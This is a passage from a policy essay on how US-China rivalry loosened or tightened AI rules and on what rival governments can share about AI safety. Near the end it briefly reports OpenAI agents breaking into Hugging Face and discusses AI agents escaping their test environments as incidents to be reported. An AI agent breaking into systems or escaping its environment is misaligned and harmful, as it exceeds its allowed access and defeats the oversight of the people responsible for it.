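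The government's role kept growing after the ban ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that the administration was choosing which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

In these events, rivalry both loosened and tightened the rules. The US government became more lenient about reviewing a model because it feared losing the lead, and weeks later became much stricter about who could use one because it feared foreign attackers. ORF Middle East had described a similar shift in early 2025, arguing that rivalry was moving governments from "safety", meaning preventing harm that a system causes by accident or bad design, towards "security", meaning protection from outside threats. A ban on foreign users is a security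 measure, and it doesn't stop a model from misbehaving for American users.

### Brussels keeps the rules for the largest models and delays others

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, began in August 2025. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet them. For their most capable models, companies that sign must report serious incidents and assess four risks: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Act's duties apply to developers whether or not they sign, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

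OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code even though the US government had lobbied against it, presumably because they wanted to keep selling in Europe. The French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Since a company usually tests a model once, before releasing it everywhere, the signatories' American users should benefit too.

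Brussels was less firm about high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one, alongside its plan to loosen the GDPR. The pause has become law, though the GDPR changes have not, and it delays the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force.

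The Commission's main practical reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. This was true, and would have been a problem even without foreign rivals. But officials also presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. Chatham House, a British research institute, attributes the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth.

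Only a small part of the European delay looks like the result of competition with China. Washington was pressing the EU, an ally, to change its rules, and the EU had to consider how the United States might retaliate, for example on trade. Fear of retaliation is different from fear of falling behind in a race. Europe may also worry about falling behind American AI companies, but those companies are from a friendly country that shares suppliers with it.

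### Beijing adds rules and promises a law

China began regulating generative AI earlier than the United States or the European Union. Its rules of July 2023 required security assessments for public chatbots and banned content that conflicted with "core socialist values". Abiri recounts that regulators softened the draft by dropping a general licensing requirement and a rule that answers be accurate, which no developer could have met. He sees this as a narrower version of the American pattern, because China protected the speed of development but kept its controls on content. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since China holds no open hearings where officials explain their choices.

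Since 2025, China has mostly added requirements for AI. From 1 September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels are visible to users, and others are in the file's metadata so that platforms can detect them. Officials presented the rule as a way to limit false information. It applies to services in China, and foreign rivalry played no evident part in it.

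Two weeks later a national standards committee published the second version of China's AI safety governance framework. It covers dangers that also concern Western laboratories, including loss of human control, help with making weapons, and misuse of open-weight models. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. But Chinese regulators can draw on its list of risks when they write binding standards, and some of those risks closely match those in the European code.

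On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). At the time, the US federal government was trying to stop states from regulating AI. China's announcement is only a promise, and how strict the standards are will depend on a text that has not been published. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is lowering its standards to keep up with the United States.

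In October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. The draft covers companies that install restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

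The exemption covers models whose weights are already on the internet, however dangerous they are. In June, by contrast, the American government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 through its developer's service, where the developer could still filter their requests. American controls on advanced chips are meant instead to slow Chinese development, and they impose no requirements on either side's models.

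### What companies promise if a rival is less careful

Companies, like governments, are tempted to loosen safeguards when rivals do, and two of the leading ones have policies that allow it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs. The revised framework stated that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

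The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects nobody once it is freely available. That is sometimes true, but if every company follows this rule, the least careful one can start a chain of reductions in safeguards, each of which looks harmless because the previous one has already happened.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now requires safety cases and reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. It is unclear whether the 2025 provision is still in force. The new procedures don't rule it out, since OpenAI could require a safety case and still accept a weaker one after a rival's release. In practice OpenAI has recently been stricter. Reuters reported that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short in alignment tests. Moonshot released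 a new model the following month.

Anthropic's safety commitments now depend more on what its competitors do. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, although a footnote from 2024 already allowed it to lower them if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Like the leader in the race model, it plans to be most careful when it is ahead, and it promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

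Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also pointed out that governments had turned towards competitiveness and had not passed the rules it had hoped for. Weaker public rules therefore contributed to Anthropic weakening its own. The new version did, however, add regular public reports on risk, which let outsiders check more of what the company does.

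Neither policy specifies whether the rival has to be foreign. In 2025 the obvious candidates included American companies such as xAI, which released Grok 4 that July without a published safety report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete for the same customers. By 2026 Chinese open-weight models with weak safeguards, such as GLM-5.3, could also have met OpenAI's condition. Moonshot used similar reasoning when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fragmentation makes such clauses more dangerous because a company can't easily find out how careful a foreign rival is, but the clauses would exist even if every developer were American.

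The clauses also limit what the new state laws can achieve. An Illinois auditor checking a company against its own framework would have to accept a reduction the framework allows. California at least requires companies to publish and explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

### Separating rivalry from the other causes

The clearest case of rivalry weakening a rule is the postponed American order of May 2026, because the president cited China as his reason on the day of the postponement. The December 2025 order is another case. It describes a race with adversaries and argues that American companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. Even these cases have a domestic side. The December order targeted state laws in California and New York, and companies had their own reasons for wanting state laws gone.

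In its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about the burden of US state rules. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. The effects of lobbying and rivalry are hard to separate because rivalry was the lobbyists' main argument. But companies used this argument before the race for frontier models began. Abiri notes that Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This suggests at least some of the pressure for lighter AI rules would have existed without China, though it might have persuaded fewer politicians.

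The burden of regulation is easiest to see in Europe, where companies could not comply with standards that did not yet exist. Elections explain the American reversal of January 2025, and party politics probably explains part of what followed. But many legislators, including Republicans, did not oppose regulation, although they had heard the same warnings about China as the president. Nearly every senator in both parties voted against the ban on state AI laws, and no member of the Illinois House voted against the audits.

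## Safety cooperation between rival powers

Rival governments sometimes agree on safety measures while still competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. An accidental nuclear explosion could have started a war that neither side wanted, so each had a selfish reason to want the other's weapons under control. Some AI accidents could also harm both sides. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed on any requirements for AI models.

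### What the United States told other nuclear powers

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It wanted the Soviet Union to use them too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

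The United States did not always share such techniques. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares four cases.

| Period | Country | Kind of technology | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1963 | Soviet Union | Basic | Yes |
| 1990–1999 | China | Complex | No |
| 1994–2007 | Russia | Complex | Yes |
| 1998–2003 | Pakistan | Complex | No |

Earlier explanations focused on politics and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Ding argues that the technology itself also mattered. An official can explain the idea of a basic lock to a foreign counterpart. Later safety devices were part of the weapon's design, so a careless explanation could reveal how the warhead worked. Using them also takes tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire through practice and struggle to write down. To share it safely, scientists from both countries have to work together until they trust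 each other and know what to leave out.

American and Russian weapons laboratories had that kind of relationship after the Cold War. American and Chinese laboratories also exchanged visits in the 1990s, but these ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Pakistan had no comparable history of cooperation with American weapons scientists, and its officials reportedly feared that American locks would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Cryptographers had a similar worry about ciphers from the NSA.

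Politics could also explain much of this pattern. In the 1990s Russia was poor and fairly friendly, and its badly guarded nuclear material frightened US officials. With only four cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a technology's complexity from the effect of relations between the two countries. The Soviet case is the closest to today's rivalry, since Russia was no longer an enemy by 1994. The idea the United States gave the Soviet Union was one it lost almost nothing by sharing.

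Cooperation between rivals can lapse even in nuclear security. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI, an American non-profit that tries to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but without the support of a government programme.

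### The Geneva meeting of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

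Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the outcomes of the talks modest. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrow but clear statement. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it survived the change of American president two months later, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The two governments then went more than two years without an official meeting on AI.

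### Does an American lead make talks possible?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

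This may be part of the explanation, since a country that is behind gains if the leader accepts limits and has more to fear from the leader's models. But China also agreed to the Geneva talks, when the American lead was larger by most measures, and those talks achieved little. The nuclear cases also give Bessent little support, because the United States was ahead in weapon safety each time but shared its techniques with only two of the four countries.

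A lead can also make the leading country less willing to accept limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If Bessent is right, China is willing to negotiate because of the American lead, but preserving that lead is also Trump's reason for not offering much in the talks. In theory, a larger lead lets the leading country be more careful, but only if it chooses to and hostility does not grow with the lead.

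### The incident channel

Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters before the new talks that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem but might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent led the American side. Including AI in trade negotiations gives it a regular place on the agenda of officials who meet often, but also ties the talks to a tariff truce that the two presidents extended by only two months.

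Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet again by November. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that both sides confirmed the channel in their own statements, so it is better documented than most of what followed.

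The channel could be useful even between governments that don't trust each other. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company with close American ties. If agents like these had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have needed to find out quickly whether the American government had ordered it.

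However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The comparable Cold War agreement was more specific. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to warn each other if their radar picked up unidentified objects that could create such a risk, and to give advance notice of certain missile tests.

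An equivalent AI agreement would have to deal with harder cases. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a company may need weeks to discover that an AI agent has left its test environment, and it may not tell its own government straight away. The agreement would need to say, for example, whether an escape counts if it causes no damage and whether a government must report an incident at a private company. It would also have to account for the risk that a report on how a model escaped could teach the other side something about attacking computers.

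### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Pre-release testing would have been the first agenda item to bear directly on how developers build and release models.

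The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions", then said no "major" military operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single target by itself would break the first version but might be allowed under the second.

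The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xiong (2026) reported for Chinese state media, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". According to Xiong, Trump also called for more cooperation on super intelligence, but the report mentions no agreement on military decisions. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, a point Udinmwen (2026) also made in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

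None of this is binding. The channel and the dialogue rest on statements by the two governments, and the military understanding is known mostly from one minister's interview. Bessent's account of the summit did not mention any exchange on pre-release testing. The talks also did not slow the rivalry over chips. The US Commerce Department tightened controls on AI chips three days before the presidents met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

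### The competing international bodies

By then, other governments had several forums to choose from, and the two leading AI powers did not commit to a safety requirement in any of them.

| Body | Who takes part | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai in July 2026 | 29 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia; not the United States | None known |
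| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026 | Open to all UN members | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft; not the United States or China | Voluntary promises on outside testing and incident alerts |

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, largely to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. Member governments may gain training, technology or influence over later standards, and their countries' developers don't have to pass any known safety test. The proposal resembles the pattern Drezner describes, in which a great power recruits allies for its own approach. But Kazakhstan has joined both this organisation and Pax Silica, so membership is a poor guide to which safety rules a country will adopt.

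The UN dialogue has the widest reach and the least power. The General Assembly created it in 2025 for governments, companies and researchers to discuss AI, along with a scientific panel to supply evidence. It can't impose rules, and its mandate excludes military uses, the subject of the Shenzhen understanding. The United States also resists giving it a stronger role. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

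The Paris Call comes closest to a safety standard. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate", The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). It sets no deadline and no common limit on risk, so each company can decide when testing is appropriate. Google and Meta did not sign, but OpenAI and Anthropic did, and their signatures matter more than those of most governments because the two companies control some of the most capable models.

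The Paris Call and the channel between Washington and Beijing both provide for incident alerts. Alerts are probably popular because developers don't have to do anything until something has gone wrong. Alerts can limit the damage from an accident, but they don't make the first accident less likely. They can help prevent later ones only if other developers learn the cause and fix the same fault in their own systems.

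### What can be shared without helping the rival

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways that cooperation on safety could be dangerous. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, or help the rival catch up. It might also reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software. The first two risks exist because some safety techniques also make models more useful. For example, training on human feedback made chatbots less likely to give harmful answers and much better at following instructions.

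They then apply these four risks to four areas of technical work.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each side pushes for wording that favours its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems, or tampers with it |
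| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about cyberattacks |

Bucknall and colleagues consider the first two areas better suited to cooperation between rivals. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, so there is little to steal. Verification confirms a claim a developer has already made and need not reveal anything new about the model. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle. Its members could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see.

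Evaluation is riskier because a good tester tries to bring out everything a model can do. Telling models to reason step by step began as a simple trick for raising scores, and developers later built it into their products. A rival that learned a better trick from a joint test could build it into its own. But the risk depends on what is tested. Two governments could compare how often models give false or biased answers without revealing much, whereas a joint test of whether models can help with biological weapons might expose secrets.

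This ranking fits Ding's nuclear cases fairly well. A definition of an incident is like the early PAL, because one official can give it to another on paper. Skill in testing a dangerous model is more like the later devices, because much of it is tacit. In the Network's joint exercises, institutes had to compare code and logs before they could explain why their scores differed. American and Chinese institutes have no such working relationship, although individual researchers do. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it was still ahead when Bucknall and colleagues counted.

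The paper deliberately leaves aside the benefits of cooperation, and some low-risk work may have little value. A protocol that only records common knowledge is safe to share because it reveals nothing new, but for that reason it may also change very little. Verification could matter far more, because a limit on training or a promise to run certain tests means little if the other side can't check it. The two governments could start research on verification before agreeing on a limit. They could develop the methods in public and pay outsiders to look for backdoors, so that a working method exists if they later want one. Neither government has announced such a project as part of the talks.

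### The sceptics' case

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021, so a well-designed inspection system did not survive worsening relations. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such systems are hard to create. An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same transparency can show an enemy where to attack. Rivals can sign only if some level of inspection would reveal cheating without exposing too much. For AI, that level may not exist yet. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage it, and nobody has tested a method for avoiding this between hostile states.

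The military understanding faces the same difficulty in an extreme form, because no government will let a rival inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even an honest commander could satisfy the wording by having an officer approve a machine-generated list of targets after a few seconds' look at each. Under wartime pressure, either side could remove the officer from the process without the other finding out.

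Hotlines don't require inspections, but they fail if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused the call. The US wanted to prevent a misunderstanding, while China didn't want to reward behaviour it had just condemned. The new channel could fail the same way during the first serious AI incident, especially if one government suspects the other of using the conversation to find out how much it knows.

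Some sceptics also worry that talks are a substitute for stricter rules at home. A president who has announced a dialogue on superintelligence can point to it when critics ask what the government is doing about the risk. American policy since September is consistent with this worry, because Trump accepted the channel and rejected new guardrails at the same meeting. But he had resisted such rules well before the talks began, so the talks are unlikely to be the reason.

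Supporters of the talks accept much of what the sceptics describe. Edelman, a participant in unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years, said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the official dialogue depends on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Xiao, writing from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. The Tsinghua scholar who warned about mistaken attacks calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing and exercises in which both sides rehearse an AI emergency.

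The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how far the two governments' interests overlap, and less about trust. Those interests plausibly overlap on warnings about an escaped agent and on keeping powerful models away from terrorists, because neither government gains from those dangers. They overlap much less where a safety measure would slow a country's own developers, since each government would like the other to go first. Officials could test the more hopeful view with little effort by rehearsing their response to an invented incident. They would learn who answers the other side's calls and which facts each side refuses to share before they face a real incident.
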